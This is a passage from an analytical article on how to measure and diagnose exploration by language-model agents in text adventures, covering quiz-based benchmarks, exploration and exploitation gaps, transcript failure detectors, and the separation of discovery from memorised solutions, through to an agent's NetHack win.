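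The evidence scores also showed that some correct answers did not come from discovery. The same network answered 69.2% of existence questions correctly with an average evidence score of only 0.16. A player can do well on such questions by answering "no" unless the object turns up. On property questions, a network trained on just ten games answered 100% correctly in those games with an evidence score of 0.06. It had memorised the answers, and in new games it got 51.8% correct, about the same as guessing.

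### Task2Quiz

In QAit, the agent answers one question per test game. In Task2Quiz, the method in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, it answers dozens about one world after carrying out several tasks there. T2QBench, the benchmark built with this method, has 224 tasks and 1,967 questions across 30 TextWorld environments of 3 to 20 rooms each.

The tasks have to take the agent around the game world. The program lists every reachable room and usable object, creates a candidate task for each, and works out a walkthrough for each task. It then repeatedly picks the task whose walkthrough adds the most new coverage, giving extra weight to objects and interactions.

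In the house, the program would pick "take the coin" first, because its solution passes through all four rooms and uses the lamp, wardrobe, key and chest. It would then add tasks involving the drawer and the cupboard. Together, these tasks give the agent a reason to go everywhere, though an agent that fails the coin task may never see the cellar.

The questions cover five subjects: where things are, which rooms connect, what direction one room is from another, which key fits which lock, and the condition of things, such as whether a box is locked. Each question has prerequisites, the places the agent must have visited or the actions it must have tried to know the answer. If the agent has not met them, the correct answer is "non-answerable". The prompt tells the agent to give that reply when it cannot answer from what it has seen.

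GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of the tasks and answered 50.23% of the questions correctly. It did best on questions about locations (62.5%) and worst on questions about the condition of things (35.9%). The researchers conclude that too little exploration is the main bottleneck. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the test adjusts the correct answers to what the agent saw, and models did poorly on the condition of things even when their runs contained the evidence.

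The researchers also compared three memory products with a plain history of the game. Each cell gives task success, then the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Plain history | LangMem | A-MEM | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% / 54.3% | 54.5% / 52.4% | 45.5% / 54.6% | 43.3% / 52.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% / 52.4% | 51.3% / 51.7% | 42.9% / 48.3% | 39.3% / 46.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% / 58.6% | 27.7% / 56.6% | 18.3% / 60.3% | 18.3% / 55.0% |

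Every product lowered task success, by 7 to 22 points. Quiz scores changed less, from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers suggest that the products discard details when they summarise. The task results are good evidence that the products hurt play in these games. The quiz results are harder to compare because agents that went to different places had different correct answers.

### Does the quiz favour agents that explored little?

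Qwen3-32B completed far fewer tasks than the other models but had the highest quiz scores. One possible reason is that an agent that has seen little can earn most of its marks by replying "non-answerable". Suppose two agents answer the same 20 questions about a larger house:

| | Agent that searched the house | Agent that stayed near the start |
|---|---|---|
| Questions its run made answerable | 18 | 4 |
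| Of these, answered correctly | 11 | 3 |
| Questions it could not have answered | 2 | 16 |
| Of these, correctly declined | 1 | 13 |
| Quiz score | 60% | 80% |

The first agent knows 11 facts about the house and the second knows three, but the second has the higher score.

The published results fit this explanation. With a plain history, Qwen3-32B scored about the same as the other models on locations. Its lead over GPT-5.1 came mainly from connections between rooms (69.9% against 51.7%) and directions (58.9% against 45.7%). The researchers found that models often earned marks on these two subjects by answering "non-answerable" because they had not visited the necessary places.

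The bias may also explain another finding. GLM-4.6 completed all its tasks in the easy worlds and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady. The researchers interpret this to mean that doing and knowing are different abilities. But if an agent sees a smaller share of a large world, more of the correct answers will be "non-answerable", which could keep its score steady even as it learns less.

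The scoring rule therefore favours agents that explore little, provided they admit what they don't know. Its effect on the T2QBench ranking depends on how many questions each agent's run made answerable. Task success is only a rough guide to that number, since an agent can visit many rooms and still fail.

The rule keeps an agent from losing marks for every room it did not enter, which would make the quiz measure exploration and knowledge together. But accuracy on the questions the run made answerable isn't enough by itself. In the invented example, it is 61% for the agent that searched the house and 75% for the other agent, which had much less to remember. A better solution is to report three figures: the share of questions the run made answerable, the accuracy on those questions, and the accuracy in declining the rest.

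The prerequisites can also penalise good reasoning. If the prerequisite for locating the key is opening the wardrobe, the quiz marks an agent wrong for deducing the key's location after finding the drawer and cupboard empty.

### Giving every agent the same observations

Another solution is to have all the agents learn from the same record. Zhang and colleagues tested models in a text environment of three connected rooms containing twelve objects. In one condition, the model explored for up to 20 steps and chose when to stop. In the other, it read the log of a program that explored until the observations determined where everything was. Every model then answered the same kinds of questions about the layout.

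| Model | Accuracy after exploring | Accuracy with the program's log |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% | 73.6% |

GPT-5.2 reasoned best about observations it was given, but it scored 18 points lower when it had to gather them itself. It tended to go through each new door before it had finished looking around the room, and it often stopped too early. Thoroughness alone does not explain why the program's log was better. GPT-5.2 still scored 83.9% with a simpler program's log of about nine steps, fewer than the eleven it averaged when exploring for itself.

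An evaluator can also ask questions during the run to see when an agent loses a fact. Zhang and colleagues had models write out a map after every step. In about a third of checks on objects the models had already seen, the recorded position had become less accurate than it was one step earlier. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a less demanding probe, which appends a yes-or-no question to the history, compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as its next word, and subtracts an estimate of the bias the question introduces. This requires access to these scores, which many commercial models don't provide.

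### Knowing without acting

An agent may discover a fact and not use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this outside text games by placing complete solutions where agents could find them. On command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the open model gpt-oss-120b read in 97.5% of runs that a command would return the complete solution, but used the command in only 0.5%.

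Two results suggest that the agents weren't deliberately avoiding the solution as cheating or a trap. Engländer and colleagues used another language model to read the agents' reasoning and found that agents that passed over the solution generally never mentioned it. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had seen 46% of the time when it reasoned for longer, against 18% when it reasoned less. Still, a file that gives away the answer is unusual, so the rates might be quite different for an ordinary clue.

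A text-game version would be easy to build. The evaluator could leave a note in the desk drawer that reads "The key is in the wardrobe", then count how many agents read it and how many of those go to the bedroom next. *SWE-Recreation* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, similarly measures the share of a program's requirements the agent reached while exploring and how well it implemented those it reached. *SWE-Recreation* cautions that such figures don't establish the cause of a failure. An agent that read the note but didn't go to the bedroom might have run out of commands.

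As a control, an evaluator can remove the need to explore. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the agent has to collect a key and pass through a locked door in a small grid. At every step it sees the entire grid and is told whether it has the key. If it walks away from the key, it may have misread the grid, but it was not missing information.

### Dividing up the lost points

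Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, express failures of discovery and failures of use in the same unit, points. They ask how much a perfect player could earn in a fresh attempt using only what the agent has observed so far. If R\* is the most that anyone could earn, B is this perfect player's return and R is the agent's own return, then

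R\* − R = (R\* − B) + (B − R)

The first bracket is the exploration gap, the points the agent lost because it had not found enough. The second is the exploitation gap, the points the agent could have earned from what it had found.

Suppose the author of the house adds a ring worth 5 points to the kitchen cupboard, which raises the maximum to 15.

| What the agent did | Its points | Best possible from what it found | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
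|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened only the drawer | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Saw the ring but left it | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Took the ring, never found the coin | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Took the ring, opened the chest, left the coin | 5 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

The first two agents have the same score, but only the second found anything worth points. The last two also have the same score, and the last one discovered everything that matters.

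Dividing the loss this way can also show progress when the score falls. In an example from Grams and colleagues, an agent can score at most 15. It scores 9 in one attempt, the best possible with what it knows, so the whole loss of 6 is an exploration gap. In the next attempt it tries a new route and scores only 3, but learns enough for a perfect player to score 12. Its total loss doubles to 12, while the exploration gap shrinks from 6 to 3.

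Grams and colleagues applied this to models from 2024, using grids of rooms that contained balls worth 1 to 10 points. An agent could collect three balls per attempt and had several attempts at each grid. The gaps below are expressed as shares of the maximum return in the last attempt.

| Model | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Rooms explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
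| Mistral Large 2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Random moves | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected more points than o1-mini but left much more undiscovered, so a ranking by points would have put the weaker explorer first.

The instructions told agents to gather information, and an agent that explores an unknown room gives up points it could have collected elsewhere. A large exploitation gap here therefore isn't evidence that o1-mini could not use what it found. To measure that ability, the evaluator would need a final attempt in which the agent knows that only points count.

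The main obstacle in text games is working out what a perfect player would do with what the agent has found. In these grids a program can calculate the best route between known balls, but nobody has such a program for *Zork*. Grams and colleagues tried using Llama 3.3 70B instead, and the results were unreliable. It is also harder to say what an agent has found. Suppose an agent stands at the locked chest with the key but has not seen the coin inside. A perfect player that counted only observed rewards would leave the chest shut, so the lost 10 points would count toward the exploration gap. They would count toward the exploitation gap if the perfect player used common sense and opened the chest. The evaluator has to decide how to treat such cases before the run.

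## Finding failures in the transcript

Scores and coverage figures show how much an agent missed, but an evaluator has to read the transcript to find out what went wrong. Most commands in a stuck run look alike, so it helps to start reading at the point where progress stopped.

### Reading a failed run

Suppose the key is in the wardrobe and an agent plays the house like this, with a limit of 30 commands:

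| | Command | What the game prints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `go east` | Bedroom. There is a wardrobe here. A lamp is on the bed. |
| 2 | `go west` | Hall. A desk with a drawer stands against the wall. |
| 3 | `open drawer` | The drawer is empty. |
| 4 | `take lamp` | You can't see that here. |
| 5 | `take torch` | I don't know the word "torch". |
| 6 | `go east` | Bedroom. There is a wardrobe here. A lamp is on the bed. |
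| 7 | `take lamp` | Taken. |
| 8 | `go west` | Hall. A desk with a drawer stands against the wall. |
| 9 | `go north` | Kitchen. There is a cupboard here. Stairs lead down. |
| 10 | `turn on lamp` | The lamp is on. |
| 11 | `go down` | Cellar. There is a chest here. |
| 12 | `open chest` | The chest is locked. |
| 13–30 | `open chest`, 18 more times | The chest is locked. |

An evaluator can diagnose this run in six steps:

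1. Replay the commands in the simulator and record the agent's location, possessions and score after each one.
2. Rule out the interface. If the model invented the game's replies or sent malformed commands, the run is poor evidence about exploration.
3. Find the last command that earned a point or revealed something new. Here it is command 12, which revealed the lock.
4. List what the agent needed next, and check whether it had appeared in the transcript. The agent needed the key, which it had never seen. It had seen the wardrobe twice without opening it.
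5. Look further back for a mistake that made success impossible. There is none here, since the agent could still have fetched the key and taken the coin in 11 commands.
6. Test the diagnosis. Replay the run up to command 12, tell the agent that the key is in the wardrobe, and let it continue. As a control, let it also continue from the same point without the hint, because a second attempt may succeed by chance.

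The agent got stuck because it had left the wardrobe closed, though the 18 repeated commands are the most noticeable part of the run. Models also have trouble finding the original mistake in their own transcripts. Cui and colleagues read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the model could correct some mistakes that caused an immediate error, but when the error came much later, it often failed to trace it back to its source.

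### Two automatic detectors

Reading 47,000 runs this way would take too long, so Cui and colleagues automated part of the work. They divided the skills an agent needs into rule learning (working out from feedback how the game behaves), situated awareness (keeping track of the current state) and strategic action (choosing commands that lead towards the goal with limited resources). They built detectors for failures in the first two.

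The rule-learning detector goes through the transcript twice, first looking for commands that the agent keeps repeating even though the game returns an error each time, then for exact loops in the agent's behaviour, which may involve several commands. Only identical wording counts as a repeat, so an agent that tries `open chest`, `unlock chest` and `open chest with hands` doesn't trigger the detector. Such an agent may be searching for a phrase the parser accepts.

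The situated-awareness detector looks for commands that refer to something absent. It replays the run and compares each command with the true state of the world at that moment.

| Category | Condition | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | the thing is not in the game and no reply has mentioned it | `take torch` |
| Stale reference | an earlier reply mentioned the thing, but it no longer exists | `drop key`, if the game removes the key once it has opened the chest |
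| Scope violation | the thing is in a place the agent has visited and left | `take lamp` in the hall, at command 4 |

In one ScienceWorld run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed a scope violation. It saw a red wire in the workshop, walked to the kitchen and typed `take red wire` there.

These definitions have gaps. If the agent typed `take coin` at the start of the game, the command would fit none of the categories, because the coin exists but is in a room the agent has not visited. The rule-learning detector can also flag sensible behaviour, such as repeating a failed climb in a game where climbing succeeds three times in four.

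An ambiguous reply from the game makes it harder to judge where a failure began. In one *Zork I* run, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed `pray` and the game replied that enough prayers might be answered. The model prayed for 36 steps. The first few prayers were a reasonable response to the hint, and no single prayer was clearly the first mistake.

### What failure counts show

The ten highest-scoring models in TALES average between 4.4 and 9.5 detected failures per game, while the median across all 76 model configurations is 32. Cui and colleagues report that lower-ranked models tend to fail more often, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between rank and number of failures.

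Run length probably explains some of this correlation. A strong model finishes most of the generated games quickly, so it has fewer chances to fail than a weak model that uses all 100 commands. In Jericho, where few runs finish early, the same ten models average between 7.7 and 11.6 failures. Dividing failures by the number of commands would give a fairer comparison.

There are also large exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick averages only 11.6 failures per game but has a total score of 15.5%, while Gemma 4 31B averages 132.6 failures and scores 35.1%. Gemma's count exceeds the 100-command limit, so one command can evidently count as more than one failure. An agent can avoid both kinds of detected failure and still make no progress, for example by examining a new piece of scenery at every step.

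### Telling a probe from a wasted command

TALES has no detector for failures of strategic action. Such a failure would be a command that uses up time without bringing the agent closer to its goal, but a command that legitimately probes the environment can look the same.

Whether an action is a failure depends on what the agent already knew. Opening a drawer is a good way to look for a key unless the agent knows the key is elsewhere. If it learned this from the game, an evaluator can find the evidence in the transcript. But part of what a language model knows comes from its training, and as Cui and colleagues point out, nobody can directly audit that knowledge.

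Cui and colleagues marked errors by hand in 28 runs, covering seven difficult games and four configurations of Claude, and one of their labels illustrates the problem. In a ScienceWorld run where the task was to freeze some lead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the kitchen freezer. They labelled this a reasoning failure because a freezer is a very unlikely place to find lead. But a freezer is also an obvious thing to inspect for a player asked to freeze something, so the command was reasonable if the model was checking the equipment.

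*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) flags only moves that no reasonable strategy would make, so it doesn't have to judge the agent's intentions. The agents explore a grid, looking for places they must visit in a certain order. The places have arbitrary labels, so common sense doesn't help. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any unexplored square or any place where it can make progress.

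That rule alone would miss some aimless wandering. Suppose an agent in the house has visited only the hall and the kitchen and keeps walking between them. Each step south brings it closer to the bedroom and each step north brings it closer to the cellar, so every step counts as an approach to something new. Park and colleagues therefore also compute a staleness score, which covers the moves since the agent last made progress:

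S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the route, e counts each use of a passage after the second, and n counts each visit to a place after the second. When the agent has several possible targets, a move that raises S is an error. The agent in the house can walk from the kitchen to the hall and back without penalty, since a reasonable player may need to backtrack. A third trip through the same doorway raises e to 1 and counts as an error.

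Across 13 models, the logarithm of this exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while the corresponding measure for exploitation accounted for less than 1%. The close link with success is unsurprising, because an agent can't finish until it has found the places it needs. More usefully, a program can identify some wasted moves with certainty if it has a record of what the agent has seen and background knowledge is irrelevant. In a text game, this would work for repeated walking but not for the freezer.

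### Signs of a productive search

Evaluators often can't classify a single command, but they can check whether a stretch of commands is still turning up anything new. They can measure what share of the observations late in a run are new, and how often a command the agent has never tried leads to a new state.

Cui and colleagues included these signs in their comparison of five reasoning and five non-reasoning models, over 100 commands in each Jericho game.

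| Measure | Reasoning | Not reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| Runs that completed the game | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| New observations in the last quarter of the run | 52.8% | 37.9% |
| First-time commands that led to a new state | 76.5% | 65.8% |
| Runs containing a loop of repeated commands | 51.2% | 52.4% |

The reasoning models were more often still finding new things at the end of their runs, but they fell into loops about as often as the other models. The last row counts runs with any loop, however short, so the reasoning models may have escaped their loops sooner.

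New observations are an imperfect sign of progress. An agent carrying the key from the bedroom to the cellar passes only through rooms it has already seen, so it sees nothing new just as it is about to succeed. An agent can also collect new but useless descriptions by examining the scenery. If the evaluator has a list of discoverable facts, like the one *Look Before You Leap* uses to measure coverage, checking whether the late commands uncovered any of them is a better test.

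The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two groups contain different models. The reasoning group includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, while the other includes older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

Comparisons of the same model with different amounts of reasoning suggest a smaller effect. OpenAI's o3 scored 14.2% in Jericho at low reasoning effort, 15.7% at medium and 16.1% at high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.0% without reasoning and 12.5% with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens per command. In the hand-labelled runs, reasoning cut that model's errors from 10.9 to 5.7 per run, but its total TALES score rose by less than half a point, so fewer visible errors need not mean more progress. The error counts also come from a small sample. Since every repeated command counts as an error, a single loop of 36 commands would add five errors to an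 average over seven runs.

### Do repeated mistakes show a lack of metacognition?

Some researchers draw broader conclusions from transcripts. *Playing With AI*, Berry Gerrits's February 2026 study of *Zork I*, interprets repeated mistakes as a sign that the models lack metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and notice when a strategy is failing.

Gerrits tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with a basic prompt and with a detailed one based on the game's manual, running each combination five times. A run ended after 500 commands, when the player died, or when the model typed "I give up". The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of 350 points, and the average score was below 10% of the maximum. Scores were no better with the detailed prompt or with extended thinking.

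The transcripts contained many repeated mistakes. ChatGPT went back several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. Models retried commands that had failed and made the same errors in later runs, even though they could access their earlier chats. Gerrits concludes that larger models or more training data would probably not remove these limitations, but presents the findings as questions for further research.

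The low scores are credible. In TALES, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 14.8% in *Zork I*, or about 52 points, in 100 commands. The finding about thinking is weaker because the published comparison with no thinking rests mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, with five runs per setting. The listed ChatGPT models differ only in using standard or extended thinking, and Gemini is listed only with thinking on.

Repetition has other possible causes. Gerrits acknowledges that a model that returns to the mailbox may have lost track of what it observed many commands earlier. Models in TextQuests made similar errors, such as misremembering which room they had dropped an item in. An evaluator could test for memory loss by keeping "mailbox: empty" visible to the model. The failure to learn between runs is harder to interpret, because it isn't clear whether the models consulted their earlier chats.

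Some of the behaviour suggests self-monitoring. Claude sometimes gave up when it appeared to be stuck in a loop, which would require noticing the loop. In a maze of identical rooms, Claude also considered dropping objects to mark its path, which would show whether two rooms with the same description were the same room. *Playing With AI* calls this redundant because the model could retrace its steps from the chat, but a list of past moves doesn't provide that information. The idea was sound, but using the lantern as a marker in one run was a mistake because the player later needed it in the dark.

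Later results contradict the prediction that scaling would not help, at least for this game. By late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was earning every point in *Zork I* within 500 commands. These models know published solutions to the game, so their scores can't show whether they monitor their own thinking. However, Cui and colleagues found that knowledge of the solution was probably not the main difference between GPT-6 Astra and earlier models. Earlier models started a remembered sequence but fell into loops after a death or an unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra recovered.

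This kind of recovery is one of the abilities Gerrits found missing. It is also easier when the player has a known solution and can compare each result with the expected one. The transcripts are good evidence that the models of early 2026 recovered badly from failure in *Zork I*, but weak evidence about why. The later results make it less likely that the limitation is permanent.

### Are the games at fault?

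Text games have awkward parsers and eccentric puzzles, so an agent that explores badly in them might still explore well elsewhere. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three search tasks with no story, no map to remember and no unfamiliar commands. The model makes a fixed number of queries with the full history in its prompt, and its score is the best result it finds, as a share of the maximum.

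- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at chosen positions. The curve has several broad, low hills and one tall, narrow peak.
- In TreeSearch, it looks for the highest value in a branching tree, and can only query nodes next to ones it has already seen. Some branches start well and then barely improve.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 switches to on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of the conditions are identical and require four particular switches to be right at the same time.

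For each task, the researchers wrote a simple program of a few lines. In HillSearch, for example, it spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best one. These are the average scores with 48 queries:

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
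| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

A little exploration would have been enough to find a good branch in TreeSearch. The tree has six main branches, three good and three bad. The first two nodes are worth 2 and 3 in a bad branch, and 1 and 5 in a good one. A player could check the first two nodes of every branch with 12 queries, then follow a good branch to its end, worth the maximum of 45, with another 10. In the runs that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined closely, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed whichever branch it had entered to its end, which in a bad branch is worth about 16.

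In MaxSatSearch, Qwen2.5-7B tended to change only a few switches at a time. This works poorly because correcting one of the four important switches has no visible effect while any of the others is still wrong. A random setting of all the switches satisfies the repeated condition one time in 16, so the simple program, which spends its first 24 queries on random settings, satisfies it at least once in about 79% of runs.

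Dividing the 48 queries among four separate attempts, each started afresh, and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.63 to 0.94. A single attempt could have made all the same queries, so the gain shows that the model used its long attempt poorly. Periodic summaries also raised Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score, from 0.33 to as much as 0.62. But those summaries included notes on unexplored gaps and a question about whether the model was stuck, so the model had less monitoring to do itself.

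The experiment has limits as a test of today's agents. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the scores above come from one instance of each task. A check on 50 instances per task used only Qwen2.5-7B. More reasoning might not raise the scores, though, since GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three tasks at medium effort than at minimal. The researchers also designed both the traps and the simple programs, so the programs benefited from the researchers' knowledge of the tasks.

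Newer studies find early commitment in other settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two partners. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, and often stayed with the worse one to the end. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. Three models used most of their measurements to retest candidates. On artificial data, every model made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, so part of the problem was that they ran short of new candidates to try.

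Poor exploration therefore occurs outside text games too, but not in every environment. In the grid world of Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. The agent learns at each step which neighbouring squares it can enter, so it can always tell where it has not yet been. In the laboratory task, the agent has to think of new candidates and decide when one measurement is enough. A text game can require the agent both to keep track of known options and to think of new ones. It can easily list unopened cupboards, for example, but nothing indicates that a rug hides a trapdoor.

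## Telling discovery from recall

A player who has read a walkthrough of *Zork I* already knows that the rug hides a trapdoor. Maps and full solutions of the famous text games are on the web, and language models were probably trained on many of them. A model that has memorized a solution still has to read each reply and keep track of where it is, but it doesn't have to find the trapdoor by exploring.

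In the house with the locked chest, a newcomer gives each of the three containers a 1/3 chance of holding the key. An agent that remembers the solution gives the wardrobe a probability of 1 before its first command, so it gains nothing by opening the drawer. It goes straight to the wardrobe, but a newcomer also does this one time in three.

A longer run of correct first choices is less likely to be luck. A newcomer guessing at random gets five such choices right on the first try once in 243 games. But common sense also produces good guesses, so recall is clearest when an agent uses a fact that it couldn't have worked out by common sense. For example, an agent that hasn't yet found a safe's four-digit combination has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it on the first try.

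### "I know the classic walkthrough"

Sometimes a model's reasoning includes a statement that it knows the solution. Cui and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary on the first step of *Zork I* included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". They also found evidence in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning that the model's training data included information about the game.

GPT-6 Astra seems to know some games' solutions better than others. It averaged 86% in *Zork I* but only 10% in *Sorcerer*, so it either remembers little of the *Sorcerer* solution or can't apply what it remembers. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recall by subtracting the same amount from every game's score.

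An agent that remembered *Zork I* well still might not win. If it had a 99% chance of recalling each of 400 commands correctly, it would recall all of them correctly only 1.8% of the time. Yao and colleagues note that a thief appears at random in the game, so a list of commands that worked once may not work again.

Cui and colleagues think that GPT-6 Astra differs from earlier models mainly in its ability to recover from such disruptions. This is a tentative reading of the transcripts rather than an experimental result, and the automatic failure counts support it only modestly. In its first 100 commands, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 detected failures per Jericho game, not far below the 7.7 to 11.6 range for the ten top-ranked models in TALES. To test this directly, an evaluator could use the replay feature in TALES to run a good opening, add a few commands that take the player several rooms off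 course, and count the commands the model needs to return to its route.

Recovery can involve some discovery. If the thief has taken an object the agent needs, the agent has to find out where the object is now. But it already knows what it needs the object for, which is often harder to work out.

### Why the solutions didn't help earlier models

Walkthroughs of *Zork I* were on the web long before language models could play it, yet many models still played badly. In April 2026, Aiken introduced *zork-bench*, which uses text adventures to test reasoning. Derek James, a blogger who tests models on a home-made text game, took the poor results on *zork-bench* as a sign that contamination wasn't a big worry. James suggested that walkthroughs might be rare in training data, or that models might have great difficulty turning a description of someone else's play into their own commands.

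That was a reasonable view of the models available at the time. It can't be assumed of later models, which may be able to use knowledge that earlier ones could not. Low scores also don't show that the earlier models discovered, rather than recalled, the few things they found.

A low score on a famous game is therefore more informative than a high one. Much of a high score may come from the agent's memory of the game, but an agent that scores low does so despite any help from memory.

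Published test runs could make recall even easier. Cui and colleagues released more than 47,000. If a future model were trained on these runs, its training data would include solutions in the form it needs, as commands typed in reply to the game's text. For games with restrictive licences, the release contains only the commands, random seeds and scores, but anyone who has the game can regenerate the rest.

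### Looking for leaks

An evaluator can check for recall before the agent plays by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to draw the game's map or list the steps of its solution, and comparing the answer with the simulator's data. A correct answer shows that the model knows the game, but a wrong one doesn't rule out recall, since the model may still recognise a room once it reads the description. The evaluator can therefore also give the model the opening text and ask what lies beyond the first few doors.

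Another check is to look for knowledge that appears too early in a run, which the failure detectors in TALES would miss. A program could flag every command that names an object in the game before any reply or prompt has mentioned it. `Take key` would be weak evidence of recall because any player might expect a key. The name of an unusual object, or a spell the player is supposed to learn later, would be much stronger evidence.

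Neither check can prove that an agent discovered its solution. A model can follow a remembered route by choosing the right door each time, without mentioning anything it hasn't seen. Puzzle answers can also reach the agent through its harness, for example if notes from an earlier run remain in its memory. Ruling this out requires separately inspecting everything the harness puts in the prompt.

### A newly written dungeon

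A newly written game has no published solution for an agent to recall, so Cui and colleagues recommend including such games in future tests. James's dungeon is a small example. It has ten rooms, eight objects that the player can take and eleven that stay in place, and the player needs a brass, a silver and a gold key to exit.

The hardest puzzle involves a room that rotates. The player finds a handle in one room, carries it to another and fits it to a crank. Turning the crank rotates a third room, two rooms away. The rotating room has two openings, and the player can enter or leave only where an opening lines up with a doorway in the next room. A diagram beside the crank marks each direction green or red to show which passages are open.

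The player hears grinding through the walls and sees the diagram change, but has to walk away from the crank to find out what else has changed.

*Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (James, June 2026) described how models up to Claude Opus 4.8 failed. They often mistook the diagram for the puzzle itself, or thought that the crank changed the exits of the room it was in. Even models that connected the crank with the rotating room almost always misread the diagram, though some got through by luck. A green mark in the south means that the rotating room is open to the room south of it, but these models expected a door to open to the south of the room they were already in.

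Claude Fable 5 later worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but never finished the dungeon. In August, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to escape. It had to discard two false hypotheses about the crank on the way:

| Diagram | Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| East is green | The crank turns the foyer | Go east to the foyer | Nothing has changed there |
| South is green | The crank opens the gold lock | Go east to the lock | The lock is still shut, but the foyer's north passage is now open |

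The agent noticed the open passage on its way back from the lock. This was partly luck, since it had gone to the lock to test a wrong idea, but it had also noted that the trip would let it check the north arch again. It then recorded the correct link between the crank and the rotating room.

The agent needed 76 turns to finish, while a player who knew everything could do it in 48. It spent seven of the extra turns on failed attempts to use a magnifying glass, which has to focus light on a panel to reveal the silver key. The agent tested three wrong explanations and at one point put down the lantern it needed as the light source. An agent that remembered the solution would have had little reason to make these mistakes.

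James also audited the system after the win and found no hints or solutions passing between its parts, but the audit couldn't rule out a leak through training. James had described the crank puzzle online in April and explained the diagram in June, so recent enough training data could include both. The false hypotheses make such a leak unlikely for Claude Opus 5, but anyone who uses the dungeon to test a later model should assume that the solution is public.

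### How much the harness contributed

James's harness did much to organise the agent's search. It gave the agent a map to update, a record of past actions and an inventory. It made the agent consider before every action how to learn the most about its current hypotheses, and then keep, revise or discard them afterwards. The harness also maintained a graph of causes and effects, which is particularly useful for a puzzle about a distant cause.

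This help was not enough by itself, since James reported in June that a version with the map, the inventory and the cycle of hypotheses had made little difference. But he kept refining the harness on the same dungeon for four months and changed it again the night before the successful run. The win should therefore be credited to both Claude Opus 5 and a harness fitted to this game. Running an older model with the final harness, and Claude Opus 5 without it, would show how much each contributed. Testing on a second dungeon would show whether the harness helps with puzzles that James did not have in mind.

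One success proves that the combination can finish the dungeon but is weak evidence of how often it would. A combination that succeeds only 5% of the time could still win on a single attempt. The number of earlier failures also matters. If each of 50 attempts over four months had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one win would be 64%.

Luck alone doesn't convincingly explain the agent's success, because it solved several different puzzles and corrected its mistakes for good reasons. James considers the benchmark saturated, which seems premature after one complete run. James thought of randomising the paths but saw little point in continuing. Ten runs with different layouts would have given a much better estimate of how reliably the agent explores.

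### NetHack: known rules, unknown map

Generated worlds are an easier way to avoid published maps, but an agent may still know the rules from training. A win in NetHack illustrates the difference between knowing the map and knowing the rules. NetHack is a dungeon game that displays each level in text characters and takes keyboard commands, so it closely resembles text games. To win, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back up and offer it to a god, which players call ascending. A player who dies has to start a new game.

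On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra ascended in NetHack, which means it won the game, after 37,140 game turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent, as far as Kenny could determine. The agent played a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server and won on its third attempt, having come close on its first. It built its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code.

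The agent could read the game's source code, which gives the POMDP's transition and observation functions (what each action does and what the player sees afterwards). The source also contains the procedure that generates the levels, but not the particular dungeon it will produce.

| Hidden fact | Available from the source or the web | Has to be found in play |
|---|---|---|
| What a command does | yes | no |
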